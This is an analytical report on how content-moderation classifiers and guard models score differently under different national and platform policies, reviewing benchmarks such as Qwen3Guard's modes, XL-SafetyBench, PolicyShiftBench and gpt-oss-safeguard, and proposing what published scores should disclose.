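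A classifier with real faults can outscore one that perfectly applies a different policy. Suppose a third classifier flags half of the disputed items and 180 of the 200 agreed ones, missing 20 that every country prohibits. It scores 0.84 under the permissive policy, ahead of the broad classifier, and 0.87 under the strict policy, ahead of the narrow one.

The effect is larger when prohibited items are rare. If *U* items are prohibited everywhere and *D* are disputed, a classifier that matches the wrong policy has an F1 of 2*U*/(2*U* + *D*). With 20 items prohibited everywhere and 100 disputed, its F1 would be 0.29. Sexual content is often a small part of a test set, so disputed items can change that category's score greatly while hardly affecting the overall score.

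### Qwen3Guard in strict and loose mode

Published scores show similar reversals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives separate scores for strict mode, which blocks "controversial" items, and loose mode, which allows them. The table shows both scores for the largest version (8 billion parameters) on seven English sets of user prompts. Scores are F1 multiplied by 100, and the averages for the two fixed modes are calculated from the individual results.

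| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** | **90.0** |

The published average is 90.0. The Qwen Team says in a note that it used the better mode for each test set. This can never lower the average, and it raises it whenever different test sets favour different modes. Switching from strict to loose mode adds 13.9 points on ToxicChat and 12.5 on OpenAI's set, which together raise the strict average by 3.8 points.

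The choice of mode also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3Guard averages 90.0, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0 with a single setting, but it would score slightly below PolyGuard if it used either mode for every test set. PolyGuard might also have improved if the researchers had adjusted its threshold for each test set.

Having two modes is still useful, because an operator that knows its policy resembles OpenAI's can choose loose mode in advance and expect a score of about 81.3. But an operator with one policy needs only one mode, so it should use the score on the test set closest to that policy, not the average of 90.0.

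The Qwen Team also trained a version of its 4-billion-parameter model without the "controversial" label. That version averages 85.8 on the same seven sets. With the label, the model averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 with the better mode for each set. The whole gain therefore comes from matching the mode to the test, since neither mode alone averages higher than the version without the label.

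The choice of mode changes scores less when the classifier judges a chat model's answers than when it judges prompts. On seven sets of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 83.9 with the better mode, while its closest rival averages 79.9. The Qwen Team suggests that policies for prompts differ more because some developers let borderline prompts through and rely on the chat model to answer safely, while others block them.

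Other companies' models also rank differently on different test sets. WildGuard outscores Google's ShieldGemma-9B on Aegis, 89.4 to 70.3, but ShieldGemma-9B leads on OpenAI's set, 82.1 to 72.1. According to the Qwen Team, WildGuard fits the policy behind Aegis but is too restrictive for OpenAI's.

The effect of a mode also varies by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, switching the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose lowers its score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 91.3 to 53.9 in Japanese and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. Since loose mode flags fewer items, the model must be missing many more of the harmful prompts in Japanese and Arabic than in English. An operator that chose loose mode for all its markets would therefore apply a different standard in each.

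Adjusting a classifier's threshold only partly solves the problem. *FlexGuard* (2026) tested guard models under three levels of strictness, using a separate threshold for each. Qwen3Guard's F1 was still 19.2% lower for prompts and 14.8% lower for responses under the loose policy than under the strict one.

Part of such a drop may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of prohibited items and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones under any policy. Its F1 is 0.89 if the policy prohibits 30% of the items, but 0.63 if it prohibits only 5%, because wrong flags then outnumber correct ones. A looser policy can therefore lower F1 even if the classifier follows both policies equally well.

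### The same images under five policies

Aegis and OpenAI's set contain different prompts, so the prompts, rather than the policies, could explain some of the differences between them. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, avoided this problem by having human annotators label the same images under five policies. To build this test, called SafeEditBench, they took images in nine harm categories from the test set of LlavaGuard, an existing image guard model. They then used Google's image editor to make a nearly identical safe version of each unsafe one, for example by turning a weapon into a camera.

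The share of images counted as unsafe rises from 0% under L1, the most permissive policy, to 59% under L5, the strictest. The policies differ widely in their rules on sexual images.

| Policy | Rule on sexual images | Classical painting of a nude |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Allows adult material and artistic nudity | Permitted |
| L2 | No rule against sexual content | Permitted |
| L3 | Prohibits explicit nudity and sexual acts, with exceptions for art, medicine and breastfeeding | Permitted |
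| L4 | Prohibits explicit or suggestive images that lack artistic merit or narrative context | Probably permitted |
| L5 | Prohibits all artistic nudity, and any picture of a kiss | Prohibited |

Google's Gemini model generated these policies, and L5 refers to the rulers of an invented theocracy. The experiment therefore compared written policies rather than national laws. Its scores also combine all nine harm categories, so they don't measure how well any model judged sexual images.

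The next table gives the results for six models. Scores for L2 to L5 are F1 multiplied by 100. L1 has no unsafe images, so Piao and colleagues used accuracy instead.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0.0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.3 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 60.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
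| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| Piao and colleagues' best model | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

Llama Guard ranks first under L1 and last under the other four policies. Its L1 score is perfect because it flagged nothing, which is correct only when every image is allowed. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, got no verdicts right under L1 but had the best score under L5.

Under L5, even the best of the six models scores lower than a filter that blocked every image would. Such a filter would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 74. A score of 73 could therefore come from a model that applied the policy fairly well or from one that blocked nearly everything.

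In Piao and colleagues' results, scores are lowest under policies L2 and L3, perhaps partly because those policies prohibit so few images. Some models do about as well under L5 as under L4. These results don't quite fit their description, which is that models do well under the conventional policies, L3 and L4, and much worse under the counterintuitive L1 and L5.

Piao and colleagues describe their overall scores as averages across the five policies, but those scores don't match the averages of the published results. GLM-4V-9B beats Qwen2-VL-7B by 41.2 to 36.7 in the overall column, while a simple average of the five scores puts Qwen2-VL-7B ahead by 41.9 to 36.7. The test set is also small, with 62 pairs of images by one count and 128 images by another, so differences of a few points mean little.

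Piao and colleagues also trained models on one policy at a time and tested them on all five. L1 provided no unsafe examples, so ordinary supervised training on it produced a model that labeled everything safe and scored 0 under every other policy. Training on L5 raised the score under L5 from 70.3 to 84.4 but lowered it by 6.8 points under L1 and 1.4 under L2.

Developers can make a classifier look better by testing it on data that follow their own policy. QwenGuard-7B scores 84.6 on LlavaGuard's test, which uses the same policy as its training data, but 43.6 on UnsafeBench, an image test based on OpenAI's content policy. Piao and colleagues trained a model on the same data with reinforcement learning, and it scored 71.8 on LlavaGuard's test and 62.4 on UnsafeBench. The two tests rank the models in opposite order, so a buyer who saw only one test would choose a model based on which test it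 was.

### Whether a model responds to the policy at all

A model can score well under several policies even if its verdicts don't depend on which policy applies. In the example of 1,000 items, the narrow classifier gives each item the same verdict under both policies. It is 100% accurate under the permissive policy and 90% accurate under the strict one, so its average accuracy is 95%.

Researchers can detect this by testing only items whose correct label depends on the policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) presents such a test, in which annotators labelled each text separately under three criteria. On ToxicChat texts whose labels differed between two of the criteria, accuracy was 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.13 for GPT-5.2, 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.14 for Qwen2.5 7B. These figures are based on a stricter method of setting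 the labels, but the main pattern was the same with a more permissive one.

Newer models may do better, but the figures show why a high average under several policies is weak evidence that a model could switch between German and Japanese rules when an operator asks. The narrow classifier's accuracy on this measure would be zero.

### XL-SafetyBench and its ten countries

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has separate test items for each of ten countries: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Each country's set contains 450 disguised harmful requests and 100 everyday requests with a hidden cultural problem, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where the flowers signify death. Two native speakers per country reviewed the material. Choi and colleagues tested ten leading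 international models and 27 local ones on the 5,500 cases.

They use three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.
- The neutral-safe rate is the share of harmful requests that get an irrelevant or incoherent answer.
- The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of relevant answers to the everyday requests that point out the cultural problem.

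The remaining answers to harmful requests are proper refusals. Separating them from incoherent answers changes the picture for some local models.

| Local model | Attack success | Irrelevant or incoherent | Proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2 has a lower attack success rate than Sarvam, but it properly refused only 3.1% of the harmful requests and mostly failed to engage with them. CroissantLLM has the lowest attack success rate of the three, but it scored 21.6% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would give 25%. A model that cannot follow a harmful request would probably also struggle to help a school nurse write a sexual-health leaflet.

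Across the 27 local models, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent answers (correlation −0.81). Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation is partly built in, because an answer cannot count as both a successful attack and an irrelevant or incoherent answer. If all the models properly refused at the same rate, the correlation would be exactly −1. The counts for individual models are better evidence. Of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals.

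Model rankings also vary by country. In the United States, xAI's Grok 4.20 had an attack success rate of 3.1%, compared with 7.1% for Qwen3.5. In Germany, Grok's rate was 37.8% and Qwen's was 14.7%. A company that tested only in the United States would choose Grok, the less resistant of the two models in Germany.

These figures don't isolate the effect of national definitions. Each country has its own prompts in its own language, and Choi and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effects of country and language. They used information about local laws to find topics, but did not label the same item under ten legal systems. They also kept only requests that had succeeded against at least one of three other models, which may have made the test harder for some models than for others.

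Test scores also depend on how the question is asked. When users asked directly about a cultural problem, GPT-5.4 recognised it in 84.9% of cases and Grok in 83.9%. When the same problem was a detail in a longer request, the rates fell to 64.4% for GPT-5.4 and 25.4% for Grok. A test that used only direct questions would have made the two models look about equally good.

Only about 144 of the 4,500 harmful requests in XL-SafetyBench, or 3%, concern sexual content. Deepfake pornography is one of 25 topics that all ten countries share. Of the 250 topics specific to one country, about six are sexual, including secret filming in South Korea and groping on public transport in Japan. Each topic has nine prompts per country. The published results combine the sexual requests with those about other harms, such as fraud and drug trafficking.

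### Pluralis: safety, custom and local law

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing national law. It has 6,448 prompts for six Asia-Pacific locales: Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with an image, and the problem appears only when a model considers both. For example, a user shows a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral, so encouraging the gift is safe but culturally inappropriate.

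The test therefore has separate scores for safety and cultural appropriateness. The safety score takes local law into account, so advice to pack an e-cigarette can be safe in one country and unsafe in Singapore, where importing one is illegal. The harm categories stay the same, but human annotators and a group of language models judge each answer in the legal context of its locale. The models' instructions include the locale, definitions and examples but apparently no statutes, so their judgements largely depend on legal information from their training.

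Parrish and colleagues tested three unnamed models. On English prompts for Pakistan, one of them gave no unsafe answers, but 41% of its answers were culturally inappropriate. A single combined score would not have shown this difference. That percentage may represent only seven of 17 answers, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The grades can also be misleading. Parrish and colleagues compare each model with a reference model and set separate thresholds for safety and cultural appropriateness. On English prompts for India, a model with 16% unsafe answers received "Fair" for safety. On Bengali prompts for Bangladesh, the same model received "Good" for cultural appropriateness, although 43% of its answers were inappropriate. That grade is relative to the reference model, which also gave many inappropriate answers.

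Errors by the automated judges are a larger problem. For models with few violations, the judges missed between 61% and 68% of the violations humans found. If a judge misses two thirds of violations and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of 9%. Parrish and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. When they allow for disagreement between judges, many grades span two or three levels.

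Two of the eight safety categories are sexual. "Sexual Content" covers material meant to arouse, excluding clinical and artistic nudity. "Sex-Related Crimes" combines CSAM with trafficking, harassment and non-consensual acts, so a score for that category would not show how well a model handled CSAM. Most of the prompts fall under hate speech, non-violent crimes or a residual "other" category, and the published scores include no separate figures for sexual content.

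In one published example concerning sexual exploitation, a user shared a Korean chat that proposed a paid meeting and asked whether to respond positively. Two leading models warned of grooming, while a third replied that the answer depended on who had sent the message and what the user wanted. This shows that a model can miss a local form of solicitation, but one example doesn't show how often that happens.

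### What a score must disclose

Readers can compare two F1 scores only if they know which policy produced the labels for each. Developers should publish the full policy, with its date, and state whether it reflects company rules or a particular country's law. If a category contains the word "illegal", they also need to name the jurisdiction.

Developers should report results for disputed items separately. The broad classifier in the opening example flagged all 200 agreed items, all 100 disputed ones and none of the 700 permitted ones. These counts are more informative than an F1 of 0.8 because they show that every apparent error comes from the policy. If developers also publish the classifier's verdict on each item, with a label for each country, anyone can recalculate the score under another country's law. CREHate already allows this for hate speech because it gives each post five national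 labels.

Evaluations should report precision and recall alongside F1, as well as the share of prohibited items and the score of a filter that blocks everything. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of 19 guard models, reports recall, F1 and the false positive rate, which is the share of permitted items that a model flags. Unlike precision, the false positive rate doesn't automatically change when prohibited items become rarer, but it still depends on the policy. The broad classifier's rate is 12.5% under the permissive policy and zero under the strict one.

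Developers should say which threshold or mode they used and how they chose it. For a fair comparison, they should choose it on separate validation data, do the same for every competing model, and keep each choice fixed for the final test. If they choose a different mode for each test set, they should also publish each mode's average score across all the test sets.

For chat models, developers should report proper refusals, unsafe answers and incoherent answers separately. The test should also include harmless requests, such as questions about contraception, because a low attack rate or a high refusal rate doesn't show whether a model will answer them. If a language model judges the answers, developers should report how often its ratings differ from those of people from the country concerned.

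Finally, they should give the number of items for each category and country. XL-SafetyBench has 450 harmful requests for Germany, but only nine of them, all on deepfake pornography, are about sexual content. If a model resisted all nine, its true failure rate on such requests could still plausibly be almost 30%. It could be even higher, because the nine are variations on three basic requests.

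## Regional classifiers and classifiers that read the policy

One classifier cannot match every country's rules, so developers have tried two alternatives. One is to train a separate classifier for each region, so that it learns the local languages and customs. The other is to build a policy-conditioned classifier, which receives the applicable rules with each item, so an operator can change the rules without retraining it.

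### SEA-Guard's generated data

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained guard models in three sizes for eight languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Thai and Vietnamese. Safety data in most of these languages is scarce, so they had language models write it. One model drafted guidelines for each combination of topic, country and intended label. Another used the guidelines to write prompts in the voice of an invented local person, and four models wrote answers. Even when two countries share a custom, advice that suits one can be inappropriate in the other. For example, ritual bathing comes at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand.

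A model then judged each item ten times on a five-point scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Items averaging below 0.33 were labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and the rest sensitive. An item judged safe five times and harmful five times would average 0.5, so the "sensitive" label, like Qwen3Guard's "controversial", can mean only that the model's judgements were inconsistent.

After filtering, 870,000 examples per language remained. Thirty-two native speakers each checked 100 examples and found the safety label correct in about 92%. If the sample is typical, an average of roughly 70,000 examples per language are still mislabeled, though most of the errors found were in Burmese.

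The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on SEA-SafeguardBench's cultural items. The area summarises precision across all thresholds (100 is perfect).

| Model | Prompts, average | Responses, average | Content-generation prompts in Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-12B | 80.0 | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 78.0 | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 74.6 | 72.8 | 47.6 |
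| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 66.6 | 44.1 |
| LionGuard 2 | 65.7 | 44.0 | 41.9 |

SEA-Guard leads the best rival by 2 points on prompts and 1.5 on responses, which is a modest gain for so much regional data. Its main advantage is that it does well on both, while ShieldGemma is weak on responses. The test may also have favored SEA-Guard, because largely the same researchers built both and used the same three labels. The scores combine all cultural topics, so they don't show how well the model judges sexual content.

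Regional training also has a cost. When Tasawong and colleagues added generic safety data in preliminary experiments, the model got worse at cultural content.

### Singapore's LionGuard 2

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built for Singapore, whose government uses it on its own AI platform. The classifier sends each text to an OpenAI model that turns it into 3,072 numbers, and a small network then uses those numbers to score the text for six kinds of harm. The network takes up 3.2 megabytes and retrains in about a minute on an ordinary processor, whereas adapting Llama Guard 3 to the same task took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU.

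Most of LionGuard 2's 26,207 training texts are comments from Singaporean forums. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone. Using both raised the score only to 81.5. On RabakBench's texts in Singlish (Singapore's mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and other languages), LionGuard 2 scored 88.1, while the best of the commercial filters and Llama Guard models scored 69.6. In Tamil, it scored 66.6, below Google's filter at 73.4. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil examples made the Tamil scores much worse.

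The main expense in building one classifier per country is local data with labels that reflect local rules. Computing costs would not stop a company, since sixty-one networks of this size, one for each country in the INHOPE survey, would fit in 200 megabytes. Tan and colleagues used three language models as labellers, chosen because they agreed best with six human annotators, and discarded every text on which the three models disagreed. That improved the scores, but it could also remove the borderline texts on which a country's own rule matters most.

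The design also makes the classifier depend on a foreign supplier. If OpenAI changes the model that produces the numbers, the Singaporean team may have to retrain and retest the classifier.

### Users who cross borders

LionGuard 2 works well in Singapore but came last on responses in the Southeast Asian test, partly because it was not built for Thai, Vietnamese or Burmese. Language is not the whole explanation, since the classifier also scored only 47.8 on the English responses, compared with 75.4 for SEA-Guard-12B. Another reason may be that it was trained on forum comments rather than chatbot answers.

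Region is also a poor substitute for jurisdiction, because countries in the same region can have different laws. The INHOPE survey lists the Philippines, but not Thailand, among the three countries that prohibit medical images of minors. A classifier that gave a single verdict on such an image for all of Southeast Asia would be wrong in one of the two countries.

It is harder to choose a classifier for messages that cross a border. Suppose an Austrian sends a German friend an obviously unreal pornographic drawing of an invented minor, which is legal in Austria but not in Germany. The service could apply the sender's classifier, the recipient's or both. Applying both is legally safest, but it wrongly flags more permitted items. If each classifier wrongly flags 5% of permitted items, and the errors are independent, the two together will flag nearly 10%.

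Travellers have a similar problem. A German in Jakarta who asks a chatbot for erotica will get a different answer depending on whether the service applies the rules for their current location or for the country where they opened their account.

### Supplying a policy instead of moving a threshold

An ordinary classifier computes a score *s*(*x*) from the item *x*. A policy-conditioned classifier computes *s*(*x*, *P*), where *P* is the text of a policy, and returns a verdict, often with the rule the item broke. The same item can receive different scores in two countries if their policies differ.

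*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) offers simpler controls. With each request, an operator lists the categories to check and sets the blocking threshold. For example, a fiction site could turn off the political category, while a bank could focus on data leaks.

These controls are enough when two countries differ over an entire category, but not for Germany and Japan. Germany is more permissive about explicit videos of adults, which an operator could allow there by switching off the adult content category and leaving on the one for minors. Japan is more permissive about drawings of fictional minors, but switching off the category for minors to allow them would also let through images of real children. A written policy can separate the two by limiting the rule to real children.

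### gpt-oss-safeguard and its successors

OpenAI released two text-only models of this kind in October 2025, with weights that anyone can download. The operator supplies a policy, and the model reasons about it before giving a label. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model fits on a single high-end GPU.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model it was built from. This measure is so strict that, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score only about 47%.

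OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one reasoning from a policy. Reasoning is slow, so the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning classifier examines. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. But a classifier that reasons from a policy lets an operator change a rule in hours instead of weeks.

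Later tests used longer and more complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) had models read 1,000 invented conversations and list every rule each one broke. Sexual content was one of ten subjects. At the first level, the rules were independent. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the last rewrote everything in terms of invented concepts, so models couldn't rely on what they already knew.

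| Share of conversations with every broken rule identified | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The middle column matters most for law, because statutes contain many exceptions. OpenAI's guard model almost never got the full list right when it read the whole policy, but it scored above GPT-5.5's 35.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the related rules already picked out. An operator could organise a policy this way in advance. The drawback is that a policy at this level has about 29 rules, and each needs a separate judgement.

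Requiring an exactly correct list is a harsh standard here too. If errors were independent, a score of 35.3% would correspond to about 96% accuracy on each rule, and a service that only decides whether to block an item can tolerate some mistakes in the list. But Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition. A filter that did this with an exemption for education could allow pornography because it mentioned a classroom.

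Other successors extend the approach. *SingGuard* (2026) handles images as well as text and has a built-in taxonomy that an operator can narrow, widen or replace. *Jev-Guard* (2026) checks the actions of AI agents against an editable tree of rules. It reached 93.7% accuracy with an average delay of 58 milliseconds. This suggests that a classifier can follow a policy quickly, although judging an agent's actions is a different task from judging sexual content.

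### How PolicyShiftBench computes its labels

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, the most detailed test for images. It tests whether a model changes its verdict when only the policy changes. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies in seven categories, such as nudity, violence and privacy. Each of its 2,000 test items combines an image with seven policies, one per category, and the correct answer is "block" if any of the seven prohibits the image. All but three of the images are permitted in some items and prohibited in others.

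Three AI models answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows exposed genitals or has a medical purpose, and the majority answer to each question was recorded as an attribute of the image. A fixed rule then used these attributes to classify the image as "safe" or "unsafe". The general social-media policy, for instance, blocks images of exposed genitals or female nipples unless they are art or show a cultural custom or sport. INHOPE's classification schema separates facts from verdicts in a similar way.

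The table applies the five nudity rules to three pictures, assuming that the painting shows nudity but no sexual pose.

| Policy | Classical painting of a nude | Anatomical chart showing genitals | Adult in a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | Permitted | Blocked | Permitted |
| Family | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medical and educational | Blocked | Permitted | Permitted |
| Lingerie shop | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted |
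| Creative community | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

When a policy changes, someone can edit the rule and recompute every label without new annotation. Anyone who disputes a label can see whether the error is in the attributes or the rule. But a wrong attribute affects the labels under every policy that uses it. The three models agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 attributes. Similar models can share a mistake, so this is better evidence of consistency than of correctness. In a separate check, people judging the images under the policies matched the computed labels 88% to 90% of the time.

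Some attributes also contain a judgement that the method was supposed to keep out. A single attribute records "child sexual-safety risk", which covers both child nudity and sexualised poses. It doesn't record the child's age, whether the child is real or how realistic the picture is. The nudity attributes don't record consent. PolicyShiftBench can therefore test whether a model follows a rule about art or swimwear, but not whether it applies the differences between German, Finnish and Japanese law on minors.

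### The Policy Shift Score

The benchmark's main measure gives no credit for a verdict that is right under one policy only by luck. For each image and category, Song and colleagues list every pair of test items whose correct answers differ. A pair counts only if the model gets both right. If group *g* has *n*(*g*) such pairs and the model gets *c*(*g*) of them right, then

PSS = average over all groups of *c*(*g*)/*n*(*g*), multiplied by 100.

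For example, the general and creative policies above permit the painting, while the family and shop policies block it, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. A model whose only mistake is permitting it under the shop policy is 75% accurate but gets only two pairs right, so it scores 50. A model that always blocks nudity scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 25 on average.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per item |
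|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

Llama Guard 4 scored far below chance because it nearly always gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy. GuardReasoner-VL, another specialised guard model, hardly responded to the policy either, yet its F1 is higher than GPT-5.4's, so F1 alone would mislead a buyer.

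These results date from July 2026, and Llama Guard 4 is from 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may well score higher. The closest newer evidence is Majumdar and colleagues' September study of Bluesky posts, in which Gemini 3.5, given the full written policy, reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, far above the score of Bluesky's own system. The study shows that models can apply written rules, but it used only one platform's policy, so it didn't test whether they can switch between different sets of rules.

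### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard-7B is the benchmark authors' own model. In the first stage of training, it saw images with sets of policies in random order, so it couldn't rely on where a rule appeared. The second stage used 1,908 matched pairs, each with one image, a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. Alongside the usual penalties for wrong answers, training added

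*L* = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block | blocking policy) − *s*(block | permitting policy)]),

where *s* is the model's score for the answer "block" and *m* is the gap that the developers require. If *m* is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the penalty is 0.5. A model that ignores the policy gives both the same score and always pays the full penalty of 1, so it can reduce this penalty only by letting the policy affect its score.

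The first stage alone gave an average F1 of 72.9, which the second stage lowered to 59.2 without this penalty and raised to 76.9 with it. The Policy Shift Score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on policies the model had never seen, but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on policies from its first stage of training. The model also transferred to SafeEditBench, where it scored 61.7, the highest of nine models.

For a company that wants to add a country, the relevant results are those on unseen policies, where PolicyShiftGuard does worse than its average suggests. Its accuracy on them was 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini. Only one of the unseen policies, the medical one, covers nudity, so they cannot show whether a model switches between two unfamiliar nudity rules. On familiar nudity rules, PolicyShiftGuard was right 93.3% of the time and Gemini 56.2%, but PolicyShiftGuard had trained on those rules.

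Song and colleagues also found that having their model write out its reasoning lowered its F1 by 12.3 points. Zhang's team found that extra reasoning instead raised GPT-5.5's score on their broader matching measure by 14.5 points when the rules used invented concepts. Short answers are probably enough for simple visual rules, but a policy with many interacting exceptions may justify the extra time that reasoning takes.

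### From a statute to a usable policy

An operator cannot use the text of a law as a classifier's policy. Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code, for example, contains no instruction to check whether genitals are blurred. Other laws depend on facts outside the image, such as whether the person shown agreed or whether the publisher meant to cause harm. A lawyer has to turn the statute into instructions about what the classifier can observe and decide what it should do when a fact is missing. Song tested policies written in English and in the structured style of moderation rules, not statutes or policies in Japanese. OpenAI's language tests of gpt-oss-safeguard measured general knowledge rather than classification, but the larger model scored 83.5% in German and 60.2% in Yoruba, so its classification may also be less accurate in some languages.

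Courts add meaning that isn't in the statute. A policy written from Article 175 alone would miss the distinction that Japanese judges drew between Megumi Igarashi's plaster casts and her 3D-printing data. An operator could give the classifier decided cases as examples. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with past moderation decisions and found that Gemini 3.5 did about as well with examples as with written rules (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60), at roughly three times the cost. But moderation decisions are simpler than court judgments. A court's next ruling can also make both the rules and the examples out of date.

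Even a perfect policy for one country gives wrong answers when a service applies it to a user in another. A VPN can hide a user's location, and a company that uses a model through an API may not pass the location on. X faced the same difficulty when it promised to block some of Grok's images only where they were illegal. If a service misplaces 5% of its users and countries disagree on 10% of items, only about 0.5% of verdicts will be wrong for this reason, but all the errors will fall on the disputed items. When the location is unknown, the service can apply the strictest plausible policy, which brings back over-blocking, or a default policy, which somebody has to choose.

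A classifier that reads the policy can still fail if the policy is badly drafted, even when the country is known. PolicyShiftBench's general social-media policy lists medical and educational content as allowed, but its rule blocks exposed genitals unless the image is art, custom or sport. A model that followed the description could reasonably allow an anatomical chart and be marked wrong. In a live system, the same contradiction could lead a classifier to block the illustrations in a sexual-health leaflet. Operators can catch such faults by testing each new policy on a small set of items that a local lawyer has already judged.

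A clear policy can also be unjust. A censor could give a capable classifier Russia's ban on "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations without providing any training examples. PolicyShiftBench rewards the ability to follow unfamiliar rules, and a classifier uses that same ability whether a rule protects people or discriminates against them. A company that hosts a classifier can put its own limits above a customer's policy, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to prioritize such higher-level instructions. But anyone can download the model, and a government that runs its own copy writes the higher-level instructions too.

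## Whether a single taxonomy is feasible

Companies have good reason to want one taxonomy that works everywhere, because a separate policy for each country needs lawyers to write it and test items to check it. A single taxonomy could mean a single set of verdicts, with the same items blocked in every country. It could also mean a single vocabulary, with analysts everywhere describing an item in the same terms, which is then judged under each country's rules. A German and a Finnish analyst could both record "drawing, invented minor, sexual activity" and still reach different verdicts.

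Safe Online, a fund for child-protection projects, lists inconsistent classification between datasets and differing legal standards as separate barriers to sharing data on child sexual exploitation. The list is based on desk research and eight interviews, so it shows what practitioners complain about, not how common each problem is. Legal terms also vary. Kuo and Raidma found that 46 of the 61 countries they surveyed still use "child pornography" or a similar term in their laws, but replacing that term would not change what any of them prohibits.

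### The least conflict that one verdict can cause

If *a* countries prohibit a kind of material and *b* countries permit it, labelling it "prohibited" everywhere contradicts *b* national laws, and labelling it "permitted" contradicts *a*. The smallest share of countries that a single verdict can contradict is therefore

min(*a*, *b*)/(*a* + *b*).

This figure depends only on the laws, so a better classifier cannot lower it. The table applies the formula to Kuo and Raidma's counts, leaving out countries where the answer depended entirely on context or was missing. Many of the remaining answers have conditions, so the last column leaves those out too.

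| Material | Countries contradicted | Without conditional answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minors who appear to be adults | 0 of 61 (0%) | 0 of 54 (0%) |
| Realistic images of minors | 4 of 59 (7%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |
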